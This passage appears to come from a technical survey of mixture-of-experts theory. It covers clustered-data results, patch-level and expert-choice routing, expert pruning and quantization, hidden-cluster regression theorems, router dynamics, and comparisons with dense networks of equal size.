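To test the importance of clusters on real images, Chen and colleagues made a dataset called CIFAR-10-Rotate. They rotated the CIFAR-10 images by 30 degrees, merged them with the originals and trained networks to predict whether an image had been rotated. The CIFAR-10 classes can act as clusters. A tilted ship looks different from a tilted frog, but knowing that an image shows a ship doesn't help predict whether it is tilted.

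They compared single networks with mixtures of four experts of the same design, over ten runs each.

| Design | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, mixture | Rotate, single | Rotate, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.68% | 80.31% | 76.78% | 79.60% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.45% | 92.23% | 85.76% | 89.85% |
| ResNet18 | 95.51% | 95.32% | 88.23% | 92.60% |

The mixtures were slightly less accurate than the single networks on ordinary CIFAR-10, but about three to four percentage points more accurate on the rotated version. Chen and colleagues also examined the ResNet18 mixture's internal features for images with the same label. The car images from CIFAR-10 showed no clear clusters, but the rotated images did, with most of the frogs in one and most of the ships in another, although training had never used the original class labels.

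This agrees with the idea that mixtures help when each cluster in the data has its own rule, but it doesn't test Theorem 4.1. The theorem's limit doesn't apply to a ResNet18, which combines information from different parts of the image, and a single ResNet18 could presumably represent a good rule for detecting rotation. The mixture may instead do better because training is easier once the router has divided the images, or because it has four times as many expert weights. Only a comparison with larger single networks can show whether the extra weights explain the gain. The two tasks also differ in ways other than their clusters, such as the number of classes.

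Specialised experts alone don't show that a mixture improves accuracy. In image-classification experiments, *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) found that most experts became strongly associated with one or two classes, while one or two experts served many classes. This happened both when all experts contributed to each output and when only two did, with a penalty that kept the loads balanced. A router that separates classes is already doing part of the classification. In the clustered model, by contrast, the marker is independent of the label, and the router's choice is useful only because it indicates which label feature the mixture should rely on.

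## Routing individual patches to experts

The router of Chen and colleagues takes a whole input and sends it to one expert. *Patch-level Routing in Mixture-of-Experts is Provably Sample-efficient* (Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a mixture in which every expert receives only a few patches of each input. Expert $s$ has a router vector $\theta_s$ and receives the $l$ patches $x_j$ with the highest scores $\langle \theta_s, x_j\rangle$. Two experts can receive the same patch, and many patches go to no expert.

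The advantage over a single network is also different. On the data this theory covers, a single sum-over-patches network can represent the right answer and gradient descent provably finds it, but the bounds suggest that it needs many more training examples than the mixture does.

### One patch that matters among many

In this section, each input has $n$ patches, and there are $N$ training examples. One patch in each input is the signal patch, which equals $v_+$ if the label is $+1$ and $v_-$ if it is $-1$. The other $n-1$ are noise patches, whose distribution is the same in both classes. All patches have length 1.

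One of the experiments used data of this form, with each image made up of 16 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. One digit is a 1 or a 0 and determines the class, and the rest are digits from 2 to 9.

The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. It comes from $S$ groups of similar vectors (the eight irrelevant digits, for instance), and noise patches may partly resemble the features. Let $c = \langle v_+, v_-\rangle$, and let $r$ be an upper limit on the overlap between any noise patch and either feature, ignoring signs. The theorems depend on these through

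$$\delta = \frac{1}{1-\max(c^2, r^2)},$$

which is 1 if the features are perpendicular to each other and to all the noise, and grows as they become harder to tell apart.

### How the router finds the signal patch

The more complete of the two proofs covers separate training. Two router vectors, $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$, train first and then stay fixed while two experts learn. The router's loss is

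$$-\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r} y_i\Big\langle \theta_+ - \theta_-,\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_{i,j}\Big\rangle,$$

where $N_r$ is the number of examples used for this stage. Noise patches are equally common with both labels, so their contributions cancel on average. What remains is the difference between the features: the expected step adds $\frac{\eta}{2}(v_+ - v_-)$ to $\theta_+$ and subtracts it from $\theta_-$. After $T$ steps, $\theta_+$ therefore gives the signal patch $v_+$ a score of about $\frac{\eta T}{2}(1-c)$ and a noise patch $u$ a score of about $\frac{\eta T}{2}\langle v_+ - v_-, u\rangle$.

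A noise patch is a lookalike if $|\langle v_+ - v_-, u\rangle| > (1-c)/2$. Any other noise patch scores at most about half as much as the signal patch. If each input contains at most $l^*-1$ lookalikes, the signal patch is among the top $l$ whenever $l \ge l^*$. For example, with at most five lookalikes per input, an expert has to receive at least six patches to guarantee that the signal patch is among them.

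The router removes most of the noise. With $n=64$ and $l=8$, the expert for the correct class receives the signal patch and seven noise patches, instead of 63. Both kinds of network average over the patches they process, so the signal patch's share rises from 1/64 to 1/8.

### How many examples each network needs

For a target test error $\epsilon$ and any $l \ge l^*$, the theorems guarantee success with high probability if the number of training examples is at least of order

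$$N_{\text{separate}} \sim \frac{l^8 S^{12}\delta^6}{\epsilon^{16}}, \qquad N_{\text{single}} \sim \frac{n^8 S^{12}\delta^6}{\epsilon^{16}}.$$

The proof uses each example only once, so the number of examples is the batch size times the number of steps. Both factors are of order $l^4$ for the mixture and $n^4$ for the single network, so the number of examples is of order $l^8$ for the mixture and $n^8$ for the single network, a ratio of $(n/l)^8$. For the number of filters, the exponents are 10 instead of 8.

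In joint training, $M$ experts and their routers learn at the same time, and the softmax of the router's scores weights each selected patch. The number of examples becomes

$$N_{\text{joint}} \sim \frac{M^4 l^6 S^{12}\delta^6}{\epsilon^{16}}.$$

The table compares the bounds for $n=64$ and $l=8$, with eight experts in the joint case.

| Training of the mixture | Examples: single network's bound divided by the mixture's | Filters: the same ratio |
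|---|---|---|
| Separate | $8^8 \approx 16.8$ million | $8^{10} \approx 1.07$ billion |
| Joint, $M=8$ | $64^8/(8^4\cdot 8^6) \approx 262{,}000$ | about 2.1 million |

The last entry differs from the paper's summary, which gives the ratio as $n^{10}/(M^3l^6)$. The theorem's bound for the joint mixture contains an extra factor of $n^2$, so the ratio should be $n^8/(M^3l^6)$.

We shouldn't read these ratios as predictions, because both bounds give numbers of examples that are sufficient, not necessary. The bounds are also huge: with $l=8$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the mixture's exceeds $10^{23}$ examples, even ignoring $S$, $\delta$ and all constants. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two sufficient conditions isn't strictly valid, but consider it fair because they derived both with the same technique.

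I don't find that fully convincing, because the technique may suit one network better than the other. The proof keeps the experts close to their starting weights, so most filters respond to the same patches throughout training. This is close to the kernel regime, and only the router learns features in the sense used so far. The bound for the single network relies on the same restriction. A network whose filters turn towards the signal, as in the theory of Cao and colleagues, can learn to respond weakly to noise patches without a router. The theorems therefore probably overstate how much a single network loses by processing all 64 patches.

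### What joint training assumes

For separate training, the proof shows that the router learns to pass on the signal patch, but for joint training, Chowdhury and colleagues assume this. They assume that, from some step onwards, each class has an expert that receives the signal patch of every input in that class and gives it the largest weight among the $l$ patches it receives from that input. They left the proof to future work because they couldn't analyse how the routers changed while the experts were also changing.

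This is a strong assumption, because finding the signal patch is most of the problem. With only two experts and $l=8$, the assumption makes the joint bound a quarter of the separate one. More experts make the assumption easier to satisfy, since only one per class has to find the signal, but the bound grows with $M^4$. *Guided by the Experts* proves that a router and its experts can learn together, but for Gaussian inputs without patches.

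### Digits and photographs

On the images made of 16 digits, every model had 40 filters in total. The separately trained mixture had two experts with 20 filters each, the jointly trained mixture had eight with five each, and the single network had all 40. The mixtures needed 60% as many training examples as the single network to reach 95% test accuracy. The separately trained experts received two patches each, so $n/l$ was 8, as in the worked case above. For that value, the theorems' ratio of single-network to mixture training examples is 16.8 million, while the measured ratio was about 1.7.

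With only 300 training examples, the separately trained router ranked the signal patch among its top four for 95% of test images. The jointly trained router gave the signal patch the largest weight at one particular expert for 95% of images in one class and 92% in the other. The theorem's assumption therefore held approximately, although the theorem requires it to hold for every image. In joint training, accuracy fell as $l$ increased beyond the threshold $l^* = 6$, in the order the theory predicts.

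To test patch routing on real images, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the last convolutional layer of a ten-layer wide residual network with a patch-routing layer that had the same number of weights. The new layer divided the network's internal feature map into 16 patches, and each of eight experts received two. The researchers trained both networks on photographs of celebrities' faces from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 64×64 pixels. The routed network needed less than a fifth as many examples as the ordinary one to recognise smiling with 86% accuracy.

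It also trained faster on the same data. In a four-class task that combined smiling with wearing glasses, it trained on 16,000 images in 368 seconds instead of 630.

In another test, 95% of the smiling people in the training set had black hair and 95% of the non-smiling people had blond hair. Both networks became less accurate, but the routed one still did better. The proposed explanation is that the router can discard patches that show hair. The theory of separate training doesn't support this, because hair colour no longer cancels between the two classes. If black hair appears in 95% of one class and 5% of the other, training pushes the router towards it 90% as strongly as towards a perfectly reliable feature. However, the routers in this test were trained jointly with the experts, and the theory doesn't establish how such routers choose between the two features.

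Tests on CIFAR-10 give some evidence that routing helps by discarding irrelevant patches. If it does, it should help more when there are more of them. The routed network was more accurate on the original images, and its lead was larger when the experimenters shrank each image and placed it on a background of plants, or put a vehicle in one quadrant and animals in the other three. But the patches in these deep networks come from late layers and already combine information from a wider area, so the networks don't exactly meet the theory's conditions.

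### A fixed number of patches for every expert

In expert-choice routing, experts select patches, whereas in token-choice routing, the more common scheme in language models, each patch or token selects its experts. *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2022) introduced expert choice to prevent a few popular experts from receiving most of the tokens. With a batch of 4,096 tokens, 64 experts and an average of two experts per token, every expert takes exactly 128 tokens. A token can go to several experts or to none, depending on its importance.

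Token choice can also drop patches. *Routers in Vision Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes how popular experts with a fixed capacity may drop most of the tokens sent to them. But those tokens are dropped because an expert is full, whereas expert choice drops the patches that no expert ranks highly. The noise-removal argument depends on patches being dropped for their low rank.

Fixing the number of patches per expert is more restrictive in the patch theory of Chowdhury and colleagues than in the scheme of Zhou and colleagues. Each expert in the patch theory takes $l$ patches from every input, whereas Zhou and colleagues let experts fill their quota from a whole batch, so one input can supply more tokens than another. In the patch theory, an expert for smiling therefore receives $l$ patches even from a face that isn't smiling, and an expert for an object that covers 20 patches still receives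 only $l$ of them. Neither is a problem in the theory, where the evidence always fits in one patch. The threshold $l^*$ also depends on the data, so nobody knows in advance how small $l$ can safely be.

When an autoregressive language model generates text, an expert can't compare the current token with later tokens, because they don't exist yet. If training uses the whole text for the comparison, the routing leaks information about future tokens, which is one reason *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) uses token choice. For this reason, Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026) object in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* that the patch-routing theory covers only "an uncommon setting".

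Images don't have this problem, since all their patches are available at once. Neither do diffusion language models, which refine a whole sequence in repeated steps. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training reached the same loss in 10.6 hours with expert choice and about 20 hours with token choice. The number of tokens per expert can also vary between steps. Giving experts more tokens in the later steps, when most of the text was already visible, lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 37.1 to 36.5 for the same average computation.

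The routing scheme also affects what the mixture can represent. Under pure token choice, the experts' output for a patch depends on that patch alone. If the network adds these outputs, the mixture is still a sum-over-patches network, so the minimum error of 1/8 on the clustered data of Chen and colleagues still applies. Under expert choice, whether an expert processes a patch depends on the other patches, so that argument no longer works. In a transformer, earlier layers mix information between patches before routing, so the limit doesn't apply under either scheme.

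### Finding the experts that matter

In *A Provably Effective Method for Pruning Experts in Fine-tuned Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the same group later used this kind of analysis to decide which experts to remove from a trained model. They studied a pretrained mixture fine-tuned on a new two-class task. Each input again has one signal patch, but all the possible patches are now perpendicular to each other.

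If an expert's router selects its class's feature on a constant fraction of inputs at the start, it learns to select the feature every time, and the length of its router vector grows by more than $1.5\log l$. A router that almost never selects the feature at the start continues to miss it, and the length of its vector barely changes. Removing the experts whose router vectors grew least in length therefore preserves test accuracy, as long as only irrelevant experts are removed. By the theorem, all but a small number of experts can be removed if the network is trained further afterwards.

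This proof follows the routers and experts as they train together, which the 2023 paper couldn't do. To do so, it assumes that pretraining has already given some routers a partial preference for the right feature, and that the routers learn much more slowly than the experts.

The method also worked on V-MoE, a large image model with eight experts in each of six layers. On CIFAR-10, removing 75% of the experts and training again kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original and cut memory use by 60%. At most 50% of the experts could be removed on CIFAR-100 and 42% on ImageNet, presumably because tasks with more classes need more experts. V-MoE uses token choice, so router length is also useful outside the scheme covered by the proof.

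Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, gave each class a common feature and a rare one, which appears in a fraction $\alpha < 1/4$ of inputs. They assume that pretraining has assigned each expert to one of these features. The routers of experts for rare features change less in length, and these experts respond more weakly, so rounding errors in their weights do more damage. With $\alpha = 0.1$, experts for common features respond at least four times as strongly as those for rare features, and can be stored in about three fewer bits per weight.

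So an expert whose router length changes little should be removed under the 2024 theory but given extra protection under the 2026 one. The theories are compatible because the first doesn't include rare features and the second doesn't include irrelevant experts. A real model may have both, in which case heavy pruning could remove experts that matter only for unusual inputs.

The language model Mixtral 8x7B averaged 72.7% on eight benchmarks at full precision and 58.7% with two bits for every expert weight. Allocating an average of 2.5 bits by router length, with a correction for experts whose weights vary unusually widely, gave 68.4%, compared with 67.5% for the best earlier method. Router length alone is not a safe guide to how much precision an expert needs. The correction moved only 11 of 256 experts, but without it accuracy fell to 49.8% because some experts with widely varying weights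 were left with a single bit.

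## Hidden clusters in regression: mixtures of experts without patches

On the clustered data of Chen and colleagues, a single expert fails because it scores each patch separately and adds the results. Most networks have no such restriction, so it matters whether a mixture still has an advantage when every filter takes the whole input. Three later theories replace the patches with a single Gaussian vector and study regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, by Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), is the closest of the three to the patch theory. Its data also has hidden clusters, and a single network provably fails on it, but the failure comes from training.

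### One hidden direction

The simplest target in this theory is a single-index model,

$$y = f(\langle w^*, x\rangle),$$

where $x$ is a standard Gaussian vector with $d$ entries and $w^*$ is an unknown vector of length 1. The output depends on only one direction of the input. Most of the work lies in finding it, because a random filter of length 1 has an overlap with $w^*$ of only about $1/\sqrt d$.

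How hard this is depends on $f$, and the Hermite polynomials show how. The first four are

$$\mathrm{He}_1 = z,\quad \mathrm{He}_2 = z^2-1,\quad \mathrm{He}_3 = z^3-3z,\quad \mathrm{He}_4 = z^4-6z^2+3.$$

If $z$ is a standard Gaussian and $f(z)$ has finite variance, then $f$ can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of the Hermite polynomials $\mathrm{He}_1, \mathrm{He}_2, \dots$, where the product of any two different polynomials averages to zero. The information exponent of $f$ is the smallest index with a nonzero weight. For example, $z^3 = 3\,\mathrm{He}_1 + \mathrm{He}_3$ has exponent 1, while $z^3 - 3z = \mathrm{He}_3$ has exponent 3.

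Removing the linear term makes gradient descent much slower. If a filter $w$ of length 1 has overlap $u$ with $w^*$, the average of $\mathrm{He}_k(\langle w,x\rangle)\,\mathrm{He}_k(\langle w^*,x\rangle)$ is $k!\,u^k$. When $f$ has exponent $k$ and the activation contains $\mathrm{He}_k$, the gradient on a small overlap is therefore proportional to $u^{k-1}$. This is the growth law of the patch theories, with $k$ in place of $q$. For $k\ge 3$, an overlap that starts at $1/\sqrt d$ reaches constant size after a time of order $d^{(k-2)/2}$. Single examples are noisy, so the step size must be of order $d^{-k/2}$. Dividing the time by the step size gives about $d^{k-1}$ steps, each with a new example.

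*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced the exponent and proved these rates for online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses each example once. The table leaves out constants and some logarithms.

| Target $f(z)$ | Information exponent | Examples needed | For $d=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
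| $z^3$ | 1 | $d$ | 200 |
| $z^2$ | 2 | $d\log d$ | about 1,060 |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | $d^2$ | 40,000 |
| $z^4-6z^2+3$ | 4 | $d^3$ | 8 million |

For exponents of 2 or more, nearly all of these examples are used to raise the overlap to constant size, known as weak recovery. Raising it from there to near 1 takes only about $d$ more examples.

The number of examples needed depends on the training method as well as the target. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) proves that online SGD on a smoothed loss needs only about $d^{k/2}$ examples, or 40,000 instead of 8 million in the last row. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a lower bound of about $d^{k-1}$ steps for ordinary SGD too, so the larger requirement isn't due to Ben Arous and colleagues rescaling the filter to length 1 after every step.

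### Tasks that cancel

In the data of Kawata and colleagues, an input from cluster $c$ is a Gaussian vector centred on $\rho v_c$, and its target is

$$y = f_c(\langle w_c, x\rangle) + s_c\, g(\langle w_g, x\rangle) + \text{noise}.$$

The vector $v_c$ serves as the marker. It is much fainter than in the patch model, because $\rho$ grows at most like a power of $\log d$ while the noise around it has length $\sqrt d$. Each cluster has a local task $f_c$ with its own direction. All clusters share the task $g$, but its sign and strength, given by $s_c$, vary between clusters, and the $s_c$ sum to zero. Rainfall could affect crops in this way, helping them in dry regions and harming them in wet ones, so rain would seem not to matter when averaged over all regions.

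All the local tasks and the shared task have the same information exponent $k$, so within one cluster both parts are equally hard to learn. Suppose there are two clusters:

$$\text{cluster 1:}\quad y = \mathrm{He}_k(\langle w_1,x\rangle) + \mathrm{He}_k(\langle w_g,x\rangle),$$
$$\text{cluster 2:}\quad y = -\mathrm{He}_k(\langle w_2,x\rangle) - \mathrm{He}_k(\langle w_g,x\rangle).$$

Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the coefficients of $\mathrm{He}_k$ in a filter's response to the two clusters. They differ slightly because the marker shifts the filter's input. Early in training, the filter's overlaps with $w_1$ and $w_g$ follow

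$$\frac{du_1}{dt} \propto a_1 u_1^{k-1}, \qquad \frac{du_g}{dt} \propto (a_1-a_2)\,u_g^{k-1}.$$

A random filter overlaps with each marker by about $1/\sqrt d$, so $a_1-a_2$ is also about $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. Since $u_g$ starts at that size, the extra factor acts like one more power of $u_g$, raising the shared task's exponent from $k$ to $k+1$. With $d=200$, the shared task's direction grows about 14 times more slowly. Filters with positive coefficients learn $w_1$ first, and those with negative coefficients learn $w_2$ first.

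The filters have a fixed length, so a filter that turns towards $w_1$ loses overlap with other directions. For $k\ge 5$, this loss outweighs the remaining push towards $w_g$. Without this loss, slower growth would only delay learning the shared task. Kawata and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no filter's overlap with $w_g$ ever rises above its random starting size, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof uses the exact average gradient over the data distribution, so more examples wouldn't help. The result holds for any number of filters polynomial in $d$.

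A wide enough network could still represent the right function, because a filter that points partly along $v_1$ and partly along $w_g$ responds to the marker and the shared direction together. In this respect the failure resembles the one in Allen-Zhu and Li's ensemble theory. But an ensemble wouldn't fix this one, because separately trained networks all miss the same direction.

The theorem's assumptions limit what we can conclude from it. The exponent must be even and at least 5, so the easiest case the theorem covers is $\mathrm{He}_6$, for which online SGD would need about $d^5$ examples, or 320 billion for $d=200$. The theorem also assumes that the signs of a filter's coefficients never change during training, which rules out one way a filter could come to treat the clusters differently.

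The choice of loss also matters. Kawata and colleagues use a correlation loss, which falls as the average product of target and output rises. With this loss, a filter's gradient towards $w_1$ does not weaken when other filters have already learned $w_1$. With squared error, that gradient would fade once the network had fitted the local tasks, and the shared task would make up most of the remaining error. A single network might then learn the shared task late in training.

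### Training the mixture in stages

The mixture has at least about $C\log C$ experts for $C$ clusters, each a two-layer network. Its training follows a fixed schedule.

| Stage | What changes | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Random filters, router at zero | none | Each expert starts closest to one local direction |
| Exploration | Experts' filters | about $d^{k-1}$ | One filter per expert weakly recovers that direction |
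| Router learning | Router, in one large step | about $d$ | The router recognises the clusters |
| Expert learning | Experts' filters, after a restart | about $d^{k-1}$ | Experts learn the local and shared directions |

Small differences between the random starting weights determine which cluster an expert specialises in, as in the theory of Chen and colleagues. During exploration every expert receives inputs from all the clusters, so the shared task cancels, as it does for a single network, and the experts learn only local directions. The router then learns the markers from the differences between the experts, as it did on the patch data.

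The router can't learn until the experts have reached weak recovery, which takes almost all the examples that a complete single-index model would need. Exploration therefore takes as many examples as the expert training that follows it. Once the router has separated the clusters, an expert for cluster 1 receives only inputs with the same $s_1$, so the shared task no longer cancels and its exponent falls back to $k$.

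Before this last stage, the algorithm resets the experts' filters to random values. Kawata and colleagues say that the reset isn't strictly necessary, but it keeps the early learning of $w_c$ from disturbing the learning of $w_g$. With the reset, only the router carries over from exploration. The algorithm at first sends each input to one expert, but later sends it to every expert with a non-negative score, because different clusters may have different numbers of experts.

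A final regression fits the output weights, after which the mixture's average absolute error is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least 0.99. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the whole procedure uses about $d^{k-1}$ examples, the same order as a single network needs for one single-index model. Kernel ridge regression, which uses fixed features, needs about $d^p$, where $p \ge k$ is the degree of the polynomials.

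In a simulation with two clusters, $d=200$ and eight experts of 500 filters, first the experts, then the router and then the retrained experts lined up with the expected directions. All the tasks had exponent 3, an odd number that the theory excludes. Exploration used 3.5 million examples, while $d^{k-1}$ was 40,000, so the hidden constants and logarithmic factors aren't small.

The theorem shows that gradient steps can find hidden clusters under a schedule that keeps the router fixed until the experts differ. This schedule is far from ordinary training, which updates all the weights together on one loss and has no restart.

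### The router follows the experts

*Guided by the Experts*, by Liao and Kyrillidis (2025), analyses a mixture whose router and experts train together throughout. The inputs come from one standard Gaussian distribution, without clusters. The targets come from a hidden mixture, called the teacher:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{m^*}\pi(\langle v_i^*,x\rangle)\;\mathrm{He}_3(\langle w_i^*,x\rangle).$$

Here $\pi$ is the sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. The trained mixture has the same form but more experts. Its routing is soft, so every expert contributes to every output, and each expert's weight doesn't depend on the other experts' scores.

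Let $e$ be the overlap between one of the trained experts and a teacher expert, and $r$ the overlap between their router vectors. While both are small, the average product of the two experts' weighted outputs is roughly

$$6e^3\,(c_0^2 + c_1^2\, r),$$

where $c_0=1/2$ is the sigmoid's average value and $c_1\approx 0.21$ its average slope. Differentiating with respect to each overlap gives

$$\frac{de}{dt}\propto e^2, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt}\propto e^3.$$

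To leading order, neither rate depends on $r$. The expert can learn before the router does because an untrained sigmoid still gives the expert an average weight of one half. The router has almost no gradient until the expert has made progress. Dividing the second equation by the first shows that the router's gain is proportional to $e^2$. When the expert's overlap is 0.1, the router's gain is only about a twenty-fifth of what it will be when the overlap reaches 0.5.

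Liao and Kyrillidis prove that, if the mixture has at least about $m^*\log m^*$ experts, exactly one expert and its router vector converge to each teacher pair. This takes time of order $\sqrt d$, as the growth law predicts for $k=3$. The mixture learns the pairs one after another, starting with the one that had the largest overlap at initialisation. The surplus experts stay almost perpendicular to every teacher vector. Repeatedly removing the expert whose removal lowers the loss most, until no removal lowers it, leaves exactly $m^*$ experts.

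In a simulation with 5 teacher experts, 25 trained experts and $d=1000$, every teacher pair was matched to one trained pair. The theorem requires a much larger dimension, because its bound on the remaining error is of order $m^7/d^{3/2}$ for $m$ trained experts. Even ignoring constants, this bound falls below 1 for $m=25$ only when $d$ exceeds about 3 million.

Joint training on squared error is closer to practice than a four-stage schedule. But the proof assumes unlimited data and infinitely small steps, so it doesn't show how many examples training needs. The trained mixture also has exactly the right form for its targets, and it runs every expert on every input, which loses the computational saving that makes mixtures attractive. The theorem doesn't compare the mixture with a single network.

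### Linear experts that do specialise

Linear experts specialised poorly on the patch data because they all learned every label feature at the same speed. Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, prove that a different training method avoids this problem. An input from cluster $\ell$ is Gaussian around a centre $\mu_\ell^*$, and its target is $\langle\theta_\ell^*,x\rangle$ plus noise. The model has $n$ experts, each with its own centre $\mu_i$, coefficients $\theta_i$ and mixing weight $\pi_i$. When it makes predictions, it is a mixture of linear experts with a softmax router that gives expert $i$ the score

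$$\langle \mu_i, x\rangle + \log\pi_i - \tfrac12\|\mu_i\|^2.$$

The training method is gradient EM (expectation–maximisation). Each step computes the probability that each expert generated each example, then moves every centre and coefficient vector slightly to better fit the examples its expert probably generated. This amounts to gradient descent on a loss that measures how well the model describes the inputs and targets together. Ordinary training fits only the targets, so the router must learn from the experts' errors, whereas gradient EM can move a centre towards a cluster using only the positions of the inputs.

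The experts therefore don't need a nonlinear activation to become different. Each centre starts at a randomly chosen input, so it already lies in some cluster, and its expert learns that cluster's rule. As in the patch theory, initialisation decides which expert specialises in what, but here the router learns before the experts rather than after them.

The main theorem has three conditions:

- For $m$ equally common clusters, $n$ must be at least of order $m\log m$, so that every cluster probably receives a centre.
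- Any two true centres must be at least a large constant times $\sqrt{n(d+\log(n/\delta))}$ apart, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure.
- Each expert must start from a least-squares fit to the inputs near its centre.

The loss then falls below any target $\epsilon$ in a wide range within $O(1/\epsilon^3)$ steps. As in the soft-routing theorem, the gradients are exact averages over the data distribution. The separation condition is strict. For $d=10$, $n=16$ and $\delta=0.1$, the square root is already about 15.5. Candocia and colleagues suspect that the square root's growth with $n$ is an artefact of the proof.

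They ran the method on 10,000 examples with $d=10$, using up to 50 clusters and 100 experts. The success rate changed sharply across the curve $n = m\log m$, and success was rare for large $m$ when $n$ was close to $m$. Experts initialised with random coefficients did almost as well as those initialised with least squares, so the third condition seems unnecessary in practice.

The first condition may be stricter than necessary too. Sixteen random centres miss at least one of six equally common clusters about 30% of the time. Yet all 20 runs with these numbers and a separation of 8 succeeded, so some centres must have moved to clusters that had none at the start. Such moves are harder when the clusters are further apart. With only eight experts, runs succeeded less often at a separation of 12 than at 2.

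### Balancing and starved experts

Chen and colleagues suggested a penalty to even out the load across experts, but in tests by Candocia and colleagues, strong penalties made training fail more often. With 16 experts and six equally common clusters, training without a penalty always succeeded, and the effective number of experts was 6.09. Strong penalties cut the success rate to between 25% and 45%. A mild penalty raised the effective number to about 7 without reducing the success rate.

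The penalty also made it harder to remove experts from the trained mixture without losing accuracy. Mixtures trained without the penalty needed only about six of their 16 experts, while strongly balanced mixtures needed nearly all of them. When there are more experts than clusters, using the experts equally requires splitting clusters among several experts, even if the clusters are equally common.

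A large language model may not have surplus experts in this sense, but penalties affect its router too. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, trained two models with a billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens each. One used a balancing penalty. The other adjusted a bias on each expert's score, which evens out the load without adding a gradient to the router. The average cosine similarity between the router's vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty, depending on the layer, and 0.13 to 0.32 with the biases. The penalty's gradient pushes every expert's vector along every token, including tokens the expert never processes, which tends to make the vectors more alike. The penalised model also had a second router loss, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

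Ahrac and colleagues also point out that a selected expert's input weights and its router vector both receive gradients along the direction of the token's internal representation. In three released language models, higher router scores went with stronger responses inside the selected experts. In one of them, OLMoE, this correlation was already present at the first checkpoint measured, after 5,000 training steps. These results fit the idea that routers and experts shape each other, but they don't show that the experts learn first. Replacing the learned router vectors with running averages of the tokens sent to each expert made predictions only modestly worse. These averages resemble the cluster centres of Candocia and colleagues.

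Another difficulty of joint training with a softmax router is that an expert with a low routing probability recovers slowly, as *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) shows. If an expert's probability $p$ is small, the gradient on its score is proportional to $p$, and so is the change in $p$ that a given change in score produces. With two experts, if the less-used one becomes consistently better, its probability therefore grows at a rate of only about $p^2$. Recovery from a probability of 0.001 takes roughly ten times as long as from 0.01. In a simplified model where the experts also train, every expert eventually keeps a positive probability, but a few can dominate for a long time first.

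The three convergence theorems all use training setups that avoid this problem. Kawata and colleagues hold the router at zero until the experts differ, Liao and Kyrillidis use sigmoids that don't compete, and Candocia and colleagues re-optimise the mixing weights almost exactly at every step.

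## Mixtures against dense networks of equal size

A mixture of eight experts has about eight times as many weights as one expert, so it may do better only because it is bigger. Sun and colleagues raise this objection to earlier theories of mixtures, including that of Chen and colleagues. Sun and colleagues argue that a mixture can beat a dense network, which uses all its weights on every input, even when both have the same number of weights.

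Equal size can mean equal total parameters, the weights a model stores, or equal active parameters, the weights it uses on one input. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, each layer of a language model had five experts with 1,024 hidden units each, and three of them ran on each token. The dense model had 5,120 hidden units per layer instead. The two models had essentially the same number of total parameters, but the mixture had about 60% as many active ones.

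### Does the clustered-data theorem rely on extra weights?

Chen and colleagues' theorem about single networks shows that sum-over-patches networks have an error of at least 1/8, however many filters they have. Sun and colleagues therefore don't describe it fairly when they say that theories like this give the mixture "a trivial capacity advantage" by making each expert about as large as the single network.

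Chen and colleagues also matched the number of filters in their synthetic experiments, and the router added only about 6% more weights. The objection is stronger against their tests on rotated photographs, where the mixture had four times as many expert weights. The theorem covers only single networks whose patches can't interact, so it doesn't show that a mixture beats every dense network of its size.

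### Noise from the unused parts of an input

Sun and colleagues study a linear problem in which a dense model has no such restriction. Each input is a vector divided into $M$ blocks, and each example uses only one block. Block $j$ is used with probability $p_j$, in which case it contains a Gaussian vector $x_j$ with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$, and the other blocks are zero. The target is $y = \langle \beta_j, x_j\rangle$. The model receives the input with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added to every coordinate, including those of the unused blocks.

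The noise represents imprecise activations inside a large network. To support the block structure, Sun and colleagues removed small activations from the language model Llama-2 7B, grouped similar features and sorted tokens by the group they activated most. Blocks then appeared along the diagonal. This evidence is modest, because such sorting would produce faint blocks even in unstructured data.

The dense model has one coefficient for every coordinate. The mixture has the same number of coefficients, but divides them among $M$ linear experts, one per block, and its router always picks the right expert. Theorem 4.2 gives the lowest expected squared error, or risk, that each can reach with unlimited data:

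$$R_{\text{mixture}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j\,\sigma^2\,\beta_j^\top \Sigma_j(\Sigma_j+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\beta_j,$$

$$R_{\text{dense}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j\,\sigma^2\,\beta_j^\top \Sigma_j(p_j\Sigma_j+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\beta_j.$$

The formulas differ only in the extra $p_j$ inside the second inverse. Since $p_j$ is at most 1, the dense model's risk is never lower.

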